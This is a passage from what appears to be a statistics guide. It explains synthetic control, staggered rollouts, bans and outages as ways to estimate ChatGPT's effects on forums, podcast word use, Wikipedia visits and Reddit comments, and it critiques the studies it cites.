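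On a home improvement forum, for example, people both ask questions and post photographs of finished work. ChatGPT can explain how to put up a shelf, but it gives people little reason to stop showing theirs. If questions fell by 20% and photographs by 12%, something other than ChatGPT was probably reducing activity on the whole forum. Dividing 0.80 by 0.88 leaves a fall of 9.1% in questions relative to photographs. Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro developed a more formal method for such corrections, which Rambachan and Roth describe. Any such correction assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect how many photographs people posted, which would be wrong if people who stopped asking questions also stopped visiting the forum.

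A *placebo group* contains people whom the confounder affected but the AI system did not. Few such groups exist for ChatGPT because it became available to so many people at once, but a group that experienced only one of two possible causes can still help. Students preparing for the ACT, a rival American exam, had the same access to ChatGPT as those on r/Sat, but the SAT's move to a digital format didn't affect them directly. If requests for strategy advice grew only on r/Sat, the new exam format would be the better explanation, while equal growth on r/ACT would make ChatGPT more plausible.

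Burtch's Reddit results also make it less likely that layoffs at American technology companies caused a fall in posting as large as Stack Overflow's. The Reddit developer communities are in English and cover many of the same topics, so a general slump in programming should have reduced posting there too. Burtch and colleagues found no fall. They attribute this to the stronger social ties on Reddit, but those ties might also have kept unemployed programmers posting, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out layoffs.

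## Building a comparison from many series: synthetic control

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that was already changing in parallel with the exposed one. Often no such group exists, but a weighted mixture of several unexposed series, called donors, may serve instead. Synthetic control chooses the weights so that the mixture follows the exposed series as closely as possible before the event, then uses the mixture as the counterfactual.

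### One word and three donors

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT made podcast speakers use a certain word more often. The researcher also has three donor words that ChatGPT shouldn't have affected. The table shows how many episodes per 10,000 contain each word.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 18 | 21 | 24 | 36 |
| Donor A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
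| Donor B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Donor C | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| Plain average of A, B and C | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The researcher looks for the weights that make this sum over 2020, 2021 and 2022 as small as possible:

Σ (target − w_A·A − w_B·B − w_C·C)²

The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. In this example, weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 fit perfectly, so the counterfactual for 2023 is 27. The estimated effect is 36 − 27 = 9 episodes per 10,000, a rise of 33%.

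The plain average would have given a worse answer because it is flat. Difference-in-differences would then attribute the target word's whole rise of 12 since 2022 to ChatGPT, although the word was already rising by 3 a year before then.

The limits on the weights keep the mixture within the range of the donors. If the target word had appeared in only 5 episodes per 10,000 each year, no permitted weights could have matched it. An ordinary regression can match almost anything, but only by using negative weights and extrapolating beyond the data. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2021) includes a regression comparison for West Germany's economy in which four countries got negative weights.

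### Cigarette sales in California

The best-known application of the method is to California's Proposition 99, a measure voters passed in 1988 that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated the measure's effect on smoking using 38 other states as donors. It excluded states that had introduced their own large tobacco programmes or tax rises.

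The population-weighted average of the 38 states would have been a poor comparison. Californians bought 5.7 fewer packs per person than that average in 1975, 16.4 fewer in 1980 and 24.1 fewer in 1988, so the gap was widening long before the law. A mixture of Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%) matched California much better, with sales that typically differed from California's by less than two packs per person from 1970 to 1988. By 2000, California's annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower than the mixture's.

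To see how often such a gap appears by chance, Abadie and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 38 donor states, as if that state had passed the law. For each one, they divided the average squared gap after 1988 by the average squared gap before. Dividing in this way stops a state from looking unusual merely because its mixture never fitted. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of all. The p-value comes from the ranking:

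p = (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of placebo states and r is the number whose ratio was at least as large as California's. With n = 38 and r = 0, p is 1/39, or 0.026. This is the chance that the state passing the law would rank first if the law had no effect and the state had been chosen at random. States don't adopt tobacco laws at random, so the figure is better read as a measure of how unusual California was.

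The method fails for New Hampshire because its cigarette sales were higher than those of any other state in the sample in every year before the law. No average of the other states could reach that level, and New Hampshire's mixture missed by about 59 packs per person. Abadie and colleagues advise against using a synthetic control when the fit is this poor.

### Why a matched past can predict the future

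Abadie and colleagues justify the method with a model in which shared influences affect some series more than others. In a simple version, the outcome of series i in month t without the event is

Y_it = δ_t + λ_t·μ_i + e_it

The term δ_t shifts every series by the same amount. λ_t is the strength of some other influence in month t, and μ_i is how strongly series i responds to it. On podcasts, the influence might be pandemic news, which would affect the word "dose" much more than the word "arc". The last term, e_it, is chance variation.

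Difference-in-differences removes μ_i only if λ_t stays the same. Otherwise, subtracting one series' change from the other's leaves an error of (λ_after − λ_before) × (μ_exposed − μ_comparison). With a synthetic control, the error is λ_t × (μ_exposed − Σ w_j·μ_j), which is zero if the mixture responds to the influence as strongly as the exposed series does.

Nobody can observe μ directly, but a mixture that has followed the exposed series through years of rises and falls probably responds to the same influences. A match over a few months could easily be luck, especially with a hundred donors to choose from.

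### Did podcast speakers pick up ChatGPT's words?

Yakura and colleagues had no unexposed group of speakers for their podcast study, so they built synthetic controls from other words instead.

Their 2026 version covers 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours, that passed their screening for unscripted conversation. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had its models edit scientific abstracts by human authors, then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing:

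score = ln(odds of the word in edited abstracts) − ln(odds in the originals)

If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds rise elevenfold, from 0.0101 to 0.111, and its score is ln(11), or 2.4. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so editing multiplied its odds by more than 50.

They also used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. For example, ChatGPT uses the word "swift" especially often, but podcast speakers who say it may mean Taylor Swift.

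For each target word, Yakura and colleagues then chose donors in three steps:

1. Leave out the 20 words closest to it in meaning. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" becomes rarer and would exaggerate the effect.
2. Keep the half of the remaining words with scores closest to zero, which ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids.
3. From these, take the 100 whose use had followed the target word's most closely over the six years before the launch.

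They smoothed the monthly figures before fitting the weights so that the mixture wouldn't fit random fluctuations. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the largest weights were on "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%).

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control in each type of podcast, with 95% intervals in brackets.

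| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the launch | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Broad sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The rise is convincing only in science and technology, where speakers were probably most exposed to AI-edited text. The increase hardly changed when the ten shows that used the word most were left out, so it didn't come from just a few heavy users. The estimates for business and education are fairly large but uncertain, and there is no sign of a rise in sports.

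By the winter of 2025–26, "delve" was below its control in all five groups, though only the broad sample's interval excludes zero. Its use in medical abstracts had started falling earlier, from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025 (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*).

One reason is that OpenAI's models stopped overusing the word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts from one large collection, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, compared with 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 used the word slightly less often than human authors did. This could explain why the rise faded, but not why "delve" would end up below its control. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI.

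The broad sample fits that explanation, since a 35% shortfall after a rise of only 9% is more than a return to normal. But the evidence is weak, because Yakura and colleagues hadn't predicted the fall, its p-value is 0.050, and a mixture of words fitted to data up to 2022 becomes less reliable three years later.

### Evidence that ChatGPT was the cause

"Delve" is only one word, and a famous one, so a stronger test uses the 36 words in the top 1% of scores. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of them grew faster relative to their controls after the launch than before it. For 13 of these, the 95% interval for the change in growth was entirely above zero. If ChatGPT had no effect, we would expect about one of the 36 words to have such an interval by chance.

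That count may make the result look stronger than it is, because the model behind the intervals treats each month's error as independent. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the scores among all 3,535 words 1,000 times to see how much growth would speed up in a random group of 36 words. Annual growth rose by more than about 3 percentage points in only 5% of the random groups, compared with about 7 points in the real group. Over 18 months, 7 points a year adds up to about 11%, so the 44% rise for "delve" is far from typical.

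Words that ChatGPT favours more also changed more. The average change is about 6 points a year for the top 2% of words, compared with 7 for the top 1%, and most words further down show little change. A general shift in what podcasts discuss wouldn't obviously follow ChatGPT's preferences so closely. Topics did shift, though. When Yakura and colleagues ignored the scores and looked for the largest changes of any kind, the steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", while "gpu" and "python" rose. Choosing the target words by score kept these topical words out of the estimate.

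To check whether ChatGPT merely favours words that were already coming into fashion, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with the launch date moved back month by month. They tried 28 earlier dates, all with 18-month follow-up periods that ended before ChatGPT existed. At every one, use of the favoured words sped up less than it did at the real launch, which gives a p-value of 1/29, or 0.034. This evidence is useful but weaker than 28 separate tests would be, because the follow-up periods overlap so much that no more than two of them could avoid sharing data.

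The best evidence on cause comes from an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the chatbot used one word chosen at random. After twelve rounds, the participants spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles, then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

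Because the words were assigned at random, nothing about the participants can explain this difference. The result shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without noticing. But the test came minutes after the conversation and used everyday words that people already knew, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasts for months or extends to a word as unusual as "delve".

### Reasons for doubt

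The p-value for "delve" in science and technology podcasts is 0.010, but that is the lowest value the test can produce with 100 placebo words (1/101). The result also depends somewhat on the donors. When Yakura and colleagues dropped the rules on meaning and score, four placebo words ranked at least as high as "delve", and the p-value rose to 0.050. With only ten donors, "delve" still ranked first, but the lowest possible p-value was then 1/11, or 0.091.

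Interference is hard to rule out, because ChatGPT could have affected the donor words too. If it made them 5% more common, the true rise in "delve" would be 51% instead of the estimated 44%. If it made them 5% rarer, the true rise would be 37%. Yakura and colleagues argue that a gap between favoured and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. This is a good argument that the direction of the effect is right, but it doesn't support the estimate of its size.

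Another concern is that the use of a donor word can change with interest in its subject. Researchers can easily judge whether Utah is a sensible comparison for California, but explaining why "Mars" should predict "delve" is much harder. If podcasters talked about Mars half as often after 2022 because there was less news about it, the control for "delve" would be about 7% too low, and the true rise would be 34%.

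Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, although they should have if speakers were copying its whole style. This may be only weak evidence against copying, because people are more likely to notice an unusual word than a missing one, and a rare word can become more frequent without noticeably reducing the use of a common one. If "delve" rose from 10 to 14 episodes per 10,000 by replacing a word found in 1,000, the number of episodes containing the common word would fall by only 0.4%.

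The podcasts also cannot show how speakers learned the words. A scientist could have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from colleagues, or from abstracts written with chatbots. All three would count as effects of ChatGPT, but the experiment tested only the first. A similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube doesn't show this either, because academics often write their talks in advance and may use a chatbot to do so.

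Finally, the words ChatGPT uses unusually often tend to be formal. If podcast conversation became more formal for some other reason, those words would all become more common, while donor words such as "Mars" and "dose" might not.

### A smaller study with synonyms

Anderson and colleagues' podcast study controls better for formality. They examined 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with the same number of episodes from each show before and after 2022. They tracked 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI and 87 synonyms of such words, including "investigate" and "examine".

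The AI-associated words rose by 0.210 log points on average, or 23%. The synonyms rose by 0.033, or 3%, which could easily be chance. Some of the synonyms are about as formal as the AI-associated words, so a general shift towards formal speech should have raised both groups.

In Anderson's data, "delve" became 47% more common. That is close to Yakura's 44%, although Yakura's figure is relative to a control. Anderson's increase is not statistically significant because the word is so rare. The published rates imply only about 31 uses before 2022 and 50 after. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency.

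Other words don't match as well. "Crucial" had one of the clearest shifts in Yakura's study, but Anderson and colleagues found it 25% less common after 2022. Yakura and colleagues measured whether a word's growth changed in the 18 months after the launch, while Anderson and colleagues compared average use in 2023–2025 with average use mostly in 2019–2021. Both results could be right, because a word's use could start rising and still be lower than in 2019. Even so, the average across many words is more trustworthy than the result for any one of them.

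*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the two studies as finding the same convergence between human speech and chatbots. They agree on the overall direction, but Anderson's is much weaker evidence about the cause. It has no monthly trend from before ChatGPT, and Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open.

Their sample also changed over time, even though they matched the number of episodes. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so the vocabulary of one host and his guests counts for more in the later period. They also used the podcasts' own transcripts where these existed, so a software change like the one Yakura and colleagues had noticed on YouTube could have affected the transcripts.

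### When to choose synthetic control

Synthetic control is most useful when one exposed series has a long, fairly steady history and no single comparison or plain average follows it. West Germany before reunification in 1990 is a good example. Its output per person averaged $15,809 in the 1980s, compared with $13,669 for 16 other industrial countries, and the two had grown at different rates. Abadie's weighted average of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands came to $15,802 and followed West Germany's path closely for three decades.

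The method also makes it harder for researchers to choose a comparison based on the result it would produce. The weights depend only on data from before the event, so researchers can publish them before looking at what happened afterward.

Difference-in-differences is often better when there are many exposed communities, as on Reddit, because their individual ups and downs partly average out. It can also be used for a forum that is larger than any of its comparisons, since it requires only that the changes be parallel. A synthetic control can't match such a forum's raw number of posts. Converting every series to a common scale, such as posts per member, may solve this, but synthetic control is unsuitable if the forum still lies outside the range of the donors.

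No fixed threshold separates a good fit from a bad one. A practical check is to fit the weights on the first part of the history and see how well they predict the rest. If a mixture fitted to 2017–2020 mispredicts a forum's post count by 15% in 2021 and 2022, a 15% gap after ChatGPT's launch is no evidence of an effect.

A close fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate either (*Synthetic Controls in Action*, 2022). With noisy data and many donors, the weights may match chance movements that won't recur. In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) used simulations based on data from Alaska to show that the estimate can depend on seemingly minor choices, such as which software is used. The standard packages for R and Stata, two statistics programs, have different default methods for deciding which characteristics matter most for the match. Pickett and colleagues also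 found that the version that fits the past best is not reliably the right one, so researchers can't use fit to settle these choices. It is safer to report the estimate under several reasonable versions, including those that weaken it.

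## Using staged rollouts, bans and outages

Yakura and colleagues had to assume that ChatGPT did not affect the use of donor words such as "Mars" and "dose". Most studies of ChatGPT rely on a similar judgement about who or what was exposed. Occasionally, a company or government determines exposure instead. Google released AI Overviews in the United States first, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. In such cases, exposure differs by place or date for publicly documented reasons.

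### Why different start dates help

When a tool reaches one country in October and another in December, a different event could produce the same pattern only by changing the first country's series in October and the second country's only from December, which few events do.

The petition site Change.org released an AI tool for drafting petitions in stages. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got it in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the countries during those weeks and found that the tool changed the petitions' wording but not their outcomes. The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, which means it measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it.

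Even when start dates differ, an event in only one of the places can still bias the comparison. Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which could have changed the petitions they wrote that month. The researchers also ran a synthetic control analysis to check that their results did not depend on Australia, and the findings were consistent.

Different start dates can also bias the estimate when a policy's effect grows over time. Suppose a new policy raises a forum's posts by 2% of their original level each week it is in force. Forum A adopts it at the end of week 0 and forum B at the end of week 4. Between weeks 4 and 8, the effect on B grows from zero to 8%, while the effect on A grows from 8% to 16%. Both forums gain 8 percentage points, so subtracting A's change from B's gives an estimated effect of zero. An ordinary difference-in-differences regression can include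 comparisons like this one. Newer methods avoid them by comparing each forum that adopts the policy only with forums that haven't adopted it yet.

### AI Overviews and visits to Wikipedia

Google launched AI Overviews for all American users in mid-May 2024. It extended them to Britain, India, Japan and three other countries on 15 August, and to more than 100 countries in late October. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this timetable to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost to the summaries.

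Wikipedia's public figures don't show which country an article's readers are in, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used language as a stand-in for country. The October 2026 version of their paper compares monthly visits from search engines to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews in Germany or France in 2024. From May to December that year, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. They calculate that this amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month, compared with an actual total of about 1.85 billion.

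Comparing the same articles across languages removes most of the surge in readers after an event like a famous actor's death, because people look up the article in every language. It works less well for events that matter more in one country. Germany hosted the European football championship that June and Paris hosted the Olympics that July, while the American presidential election in November probably drew more readers to English articles.

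The main weakness is that the data cover only five months before the launch, December to April, so they can't be used to estimate how English readership usually changes relative to German or French readership in summer. Most American universities finish teaching in May, while German ones continue into July. If students look things up on Wikipedia during term, visits to English articles would fall first every year, and the estimated effect of AI Overviews would include that seasonal difference. The two results also hold only if drift after the launch is no more than 40% and 35%, respectively, of the worst drift before it. That is little reassurance, because the earlier drift is measured over so few months.

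### From all readers to American readers

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If AI Overviews affected only American readers, dividing the average fall of 5.1% by 0.40 gives an estimated fall of about 13% in their visits. This assumes that Americans also make up 40% of visits from search engines, and that visits by other readers of the English edition would have kept pace with visits to the German and French editions.

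It also assumes that only Americans saw the summaries, which stopped being true in August. If the exposed share of English readers was 40% until mid-August and averaged 60% from then until December, the average over the eight months is about 51%, and the implied fall among exposed readers is 10%.

These figures can be roughly checked against Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which clicks on Google's ordinary results fell by 38%. Outside audits cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that about a fifth of Google searches show a summary. If the 38% applies to those searches, the average loss across all searches is 0.20 × 38%, or about 8%. People looking for facts probably see summaries more often than people looking for a shop or a login page, so a loss of 10% to 13% for Wikipedia seems plausible. Some people also reach Wikipedia through links inside the summary, which would offset part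 of the loss.

A comparison with Japanese articles gives a much larger fall of 16.5%. It covers only May to July 2024, because AI Overviews reached Japan in August. During those months only American readers had them, so dividing by the American share of visits, 0.40, implies that Americans' visits fell by 41%. That is more than the 38% fall expected from the experiment even if every search had shown a summary, so something else probably contributed to the 16.5%.

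The school calendar is one possible explanation, since Japanese schools and universities are mostly in session until late July. The usual tests would not have detected this, because they rely on data from December to April, which can't reveal a pattern that appears every summer. English and Japanese visits showed no significant difference in trend over those months, and extending the slight difference that did exist lowers the estimate only to between 14% and 15%.

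### Why an earlier version said 15%

Zhang and colleagues cite this research as finding a fall of about 15%, a figure from the February 2026 version. That version differed in counting all page views, not only those from search engines, and in comparing English articles with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones. It also started the "after" period on 22 March 2024, when Google began testing the summaries on some American searches.

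The most important difference is that the February version measured views in plain numbers. The table shows average daily views per article, with the four other languages combined.

| | Before | After | Change in views | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |
| English relative to the others | | | −221 | −3.5% |

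A loss of 221 views is 15% of 1,458. This assumes that without AI Overviews, an English article would have lost only 21 views, the same number as a much less popular article in another language. If its views had fallen by the same percentage as the other article's, 13.5%, it would have lost 197. That would leave a loss of 45 views to attribute to AI Overviews, or 3.5% of the expected number.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan preferred plain visit counts because a publisher's income depends on them. They reported the 3.5% as a robustness check, along with an estimate of 8.1% from a method that gives popular articles more weight. The October version uses a model of proportional changes, which is a clear improvement when one group has so many more readers than the other. The 15% figure depends mostly on the choice of scale.

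### Reddit communities that Google may not cite

Google's rules allow a different kind of comparison because they bar AI Overviews from citing adult Reddit communities, which can still appear in ordinary search results. Zhang and colleagues compared 34,329 of these communities with 70,683 general ones, and checked by hand that Google followed the rule. Relative to the adult communities, comments in the general ones rose 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose 12.4%, so the increase came from more people joining in rather than from the same people writing more.

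People moving between the two groups are unlikely to explain this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found about 98% of accounts active in adult communities did not appear in general ones, although some people keep a separate account for each.

A more serious problem is that adult communities may have been changing for reasons specific to them. Their average fell from 32.3 comments a day to 28.8 (10.7%), while the average for general communities rose from 105.4 to 114.5 (8.7%). General communities therefore gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, which is 12.0% of 105.4. In proportional terms, the relative gain is nearly 22%, and more than half of that comes from the decline of the adult communities, so the result depends heavily on why they declined.

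Zhang and colleagues give good reasons to think that American age-verification laws were not responsible for the estimated rise in comments, since Reddit has too little adult content for those laws to cover it. But the rise could be due to how they chose communities. They included any community with at least 10 posts in December 2023, so the sample contains some that were short-lived or unusually busy that month. Comments in such communities would tend to fall afterwards, and if adult communities fade faster, the comparison would count the difference as an effect of AI Overviews. When the researchers required at least 50 posts, the estimated rise was 9.5%, which is somewhat smaller, as we would expect if this explanation were right, but still substantial.

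Political news may also have made general communities busier, while it would hardly have affected adult communities. Comments in general communities peaked in February 2025, the month after a new American president took office. Leaving out that month lowers the estimate only to 11.2%, but the extra interest in politics probably lasted longer.

The launch in the United States further complicates the estimate, because it came in May 2024, three months before the start date Zhang and colleagues use. Relative to adult communities, general communities had significantly fewer comments in May and June than in July. The researchers interpret the increase as an early effect of the American launch. If they are right, the "before" period already contains part of the effect, and 12.0% is too low. If something else caused the increase, the two groups were already diverging, and 12.0% may be too high.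 Moving the start date to May gives 10.1%, which fits either explanation.

The evidence is therefore weaker than for Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia result has weaknesses too. A rise in comments is plausible, but its size is very uncertain, particularly since the estimate holds only if any drift between the groups was modest.

### How Wikipedia could lose visits while Reddit gained comments

The two results are compatible because one concerns visits and the other concerns comments. If 1,000 people a day click through from Google to a Reddit discussion and 1% of them comment, the discussion gets 10 comments a day. If summaries then cut the clicks by 38%, 620 people still arrive. These are likely to be the people who wanted a discussion rather than a quick fact, so perhaps 1.8% of them comment, which gives about 11 comments a day.

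Zhang and colleagues propose a different explanation, that the summaries bring in new visitors. When a summary states a fact completely, the searcher has no need to open the page. But a summary can't reproduce a long argument about, for example, whether to move to Paris, so a citation to that argument may draw in people who would not otherwise have found it.

To test this, they had a language model sort the communities into those that mainly offer facts and those that mainly offer opinions and experience. After the launch, the experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, compared with 7.7 for the fact-based communities. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the figures are absolute counts rather than percentages, so part of it may arise because the experience-based communities were busier to begin with. The fact-based communities also gained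 comments, so the explanation can't simply be that summaries replace facts.

In August 2025 Google launched AI Mode worldwide, letting people ask follow-up questions instead of reading a fixed summary. The additional gain in comments for experience-based communities then disappeared, and by November the overall gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were now turning to Google for the conversation they had previously sought on Reddit. The timing supports this conclusion, because the gain had been steady from April to July. However, the same pattern would appear if a temporary surge in the general communities had coincidentally ended that autumn.

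### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off access for users there. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) examined the work of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, comparing Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the ban.

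Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new software version fell by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days, or about half the average of 2.4%. There was no clear difference over the next three working days.

A 50% fall is hard to believe as an effect of losing ChatGPT. People who relied on the tool, which was only four months old, would have to have made at least half of all releases before losing it and none afterwards. Chance probably accounts for part of the fall, because the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 91%. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures in two groups of programmers, and this was the only clear result among the eight. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 34%. They named releases as their preferred measure, which makes the result somewhat more credible, but total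 activity on GitHub showed no clear change.

Many Italians also got round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a synthetic control to study Google searches about VPNs. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban, these searches were 52 points above the expected level on Google's relative scale. The gap faded over the next three days. The programmers' quick recovery doesn't show that they could do without ChatGPT, because some of them had probably regained access to it.

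The end of the ban provides a second test. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before the ban, during it and after OpenAI restored access. If ChatGPT affects an outcome, the change that appeared when the ban began should reverse when it ended. Another event could produce the same pattern only if it began and ended on roughly the same dates. The estimate would still cover only a few weeks in the spring of 2023, when far fewer people used ChatGPT than do now.

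### What an outage could show

When ChatGPT goes down for a few hours, researchers can compare the number of questions posted on a forum during the outage with the number posted in the same hours of neighbouring weeks. Slow changes, such as a long decline or a new moderation policy, hardly matter over such a short time. If people ask each other when they can't ask a chatbot, the number of questions should rise during the outage and fall again when it ends.

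A single outage provides little information, though. A forum that gets 100 questions an hour should get about 400 during a four-hour outage. If people post independently, chance alone will often move that number by as much as 39, or about 10%, so a 5% rise couldn't be distinguished from chance. With 25 such outages, the expected total is 10,000 questions, and the variation due to chance shrinks to about 2%.

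Researchers would also need to leave out posts asking whether ChatGPT is down, which would otherwise look like people returning to the forum. Outages may be more common when demand is high, for instance at the end of a university term, when students also have more questions for each other. Comparing the forum with communities that ChatGPT can't replace would help separate the effect of an outage from the effect of a busy period.

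If questions didn't rise during an outage, that would be weak evidence about ChatGPT's total effect, because someone with a question about tax can wait until the evening or open a rival chatbot. An outage shows what people do when one chatbot briefly stops working, not how they would behave if chatbots had never existed.

### Wikipedia in countries without ChatGPT

Some countries had no official access to ChatGPT for a year or more, which is long enough for people elsewhere to get into the habit of using it. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compares six Wikipedia language editions from places where ChatGPT was available with six whose speakers live mainly in countries where it was not. It uses three years of data, ending in January 2024, and allows each language its own trend and seasonal pattern. The table shows the estimated change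 in page views after ChatGPT's launch.

| ChatGPT available | Change | ChatGPT unavailable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +18.3% | Farsi | +30.3% |
| Italian | +14.8% | Vietnamese | +20.7% |
| Swedish | +10.2% | Uzbek | +20.0% |
| Urdu | +8.5% | Amharic | +15.4% |
| English | +7.5% | Tigrinya | +12.9% |
| Swahili | −8.5% | Russian | −5.6% |

Views rose in five of the six languages where ChatGPT was available and in five of the six where it was not. Reeves and colleagues note that the rises were generally larger where ChatGPT was unavailable, and suggest that ChatGPT may have limited growth elsewhere. On average, views in the languages with ChatGPT fell by 6% relative to those without it.

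That difference could easily be chance. If each language counts as one observation, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 7%. The groups overlap considerably, and one language can change the average a lot. Iran restricted internet access during the protests of autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch, and a recovery from those restrictions may explain part of the large rise in Farsi. Without Farsi, the difference between the groups shrinks to less than 4%.

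The two groups also differ in many ways besides access. Reeves and colleagues couldn't adjust for national events, and they note that bots may have more influence on small editions. Results for editing are even less stable, with an estimated fall of 71% in the Uzbek edition. The comparison still makes a fall in Wikipedia's readership as large as Stack Overflow's 25% unlikely in ChatGPT's first year, but it can't distinguish a 5% loss from no loss.

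### Sites that banned AI answers

By April 2023, 18 communities on the Stack Exchange network had banned answers written by AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 85 similar communities that had no ban. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13%. The number of answers per question didn't change, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from a typical level of about 16%.

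Both changes appeared only in communities outside science and technology, such as those on language and the arts. Ma and colleagues suggest that people there value human replies more, so the promise of human answers encouraged them to ask. Without chatbots, people took longer to answer. Enforcement may also have directly caused some of the fall in accepted answers, since moderators deleted AI answers that askers might have accepted.

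The estimated 13% rise in questions is uncertain. The bans began at different times, and when Ma and colleagues compared each community only with those that had not yet banned AI answers, the estimated overall rise was about 7%, with an interval from a 6% fall to a 23% rise. For communities outside science and technology, the estimated rise was still 18%, but the interval started at 1%.

There are other reasons for caution. Many communities had only about five weeks of data before their ban, including Christmas. Moderators also chose whether to impose a ban, perhaps because they noticed a change in their community. Ma and colleagues matched communities on activity and found similar levels of AI use beforehand, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Their detector flagged only 3.6% of answers as machine-written, so it is a little surprising that removing them would bring in so many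 more questions. Most people who ask a single question have also probably never read the site's AI policy.

Stack Overflow also had a ban. *Unraveling the Impact* compared it with a programming community on Reddit and found that after the ban, Stack Overflow had fewer questions and answers, but the answers were longer and received more votes. However, Stack Overflow announced its ban within a week of ChatGPT's launch. If ChatGPT drew people away from Stack Overflow but not from Reddit, as Burtch and colleagues found, the number of posts would have fallen this way even without a ban. The longer answers are somewhat better evidence of the ban's effect, because a ban on quick machine-written replies gives people a reason to write more themselves. *Unraveling the Impact* supports that finding with an experiment on 440 people.

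### Why removing AI does not undo its adoption

Ma and colleagues explain why a 13% rise in questions when a site bans AI text doesn't imply that AI had reduced questions by a similar amount. The ban controls what appears on the site, but people can still take their questions to ChatGPT. It therefore reveals little about how many people left because they preferred asking a chatbot, which is the main concern in studies of Stack Overflow.

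Blocking ChatGPT itself comes closer to reversing adoption, but a short block can still make the estimated effect too large or too small. The estimate can be too small because a forum takes time to recover. Suppose 90% of a forum's questions were answered before ChatGPT and only 40% are now, because the experts who used to reply have left. Someone who returns during a one-day outage will find the forum much less useful than before, and the experts won't come back for just one day.

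A sudden block can also overstate the effect. A programmer who has planned the week around ChatGPT loses time when it disappears, and may lose more looking for a VPN. Someone who had never had the tool would have planned differently and avoided both delays. The fall on Stack Overflow built up over months. To measure its reversal, a researcher would need a block that lasted for months, was hard to avoid, and covered enough of a forum's members for the others to notice their return.

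## A full audit: did generative AI cause the fall in online job adverts?

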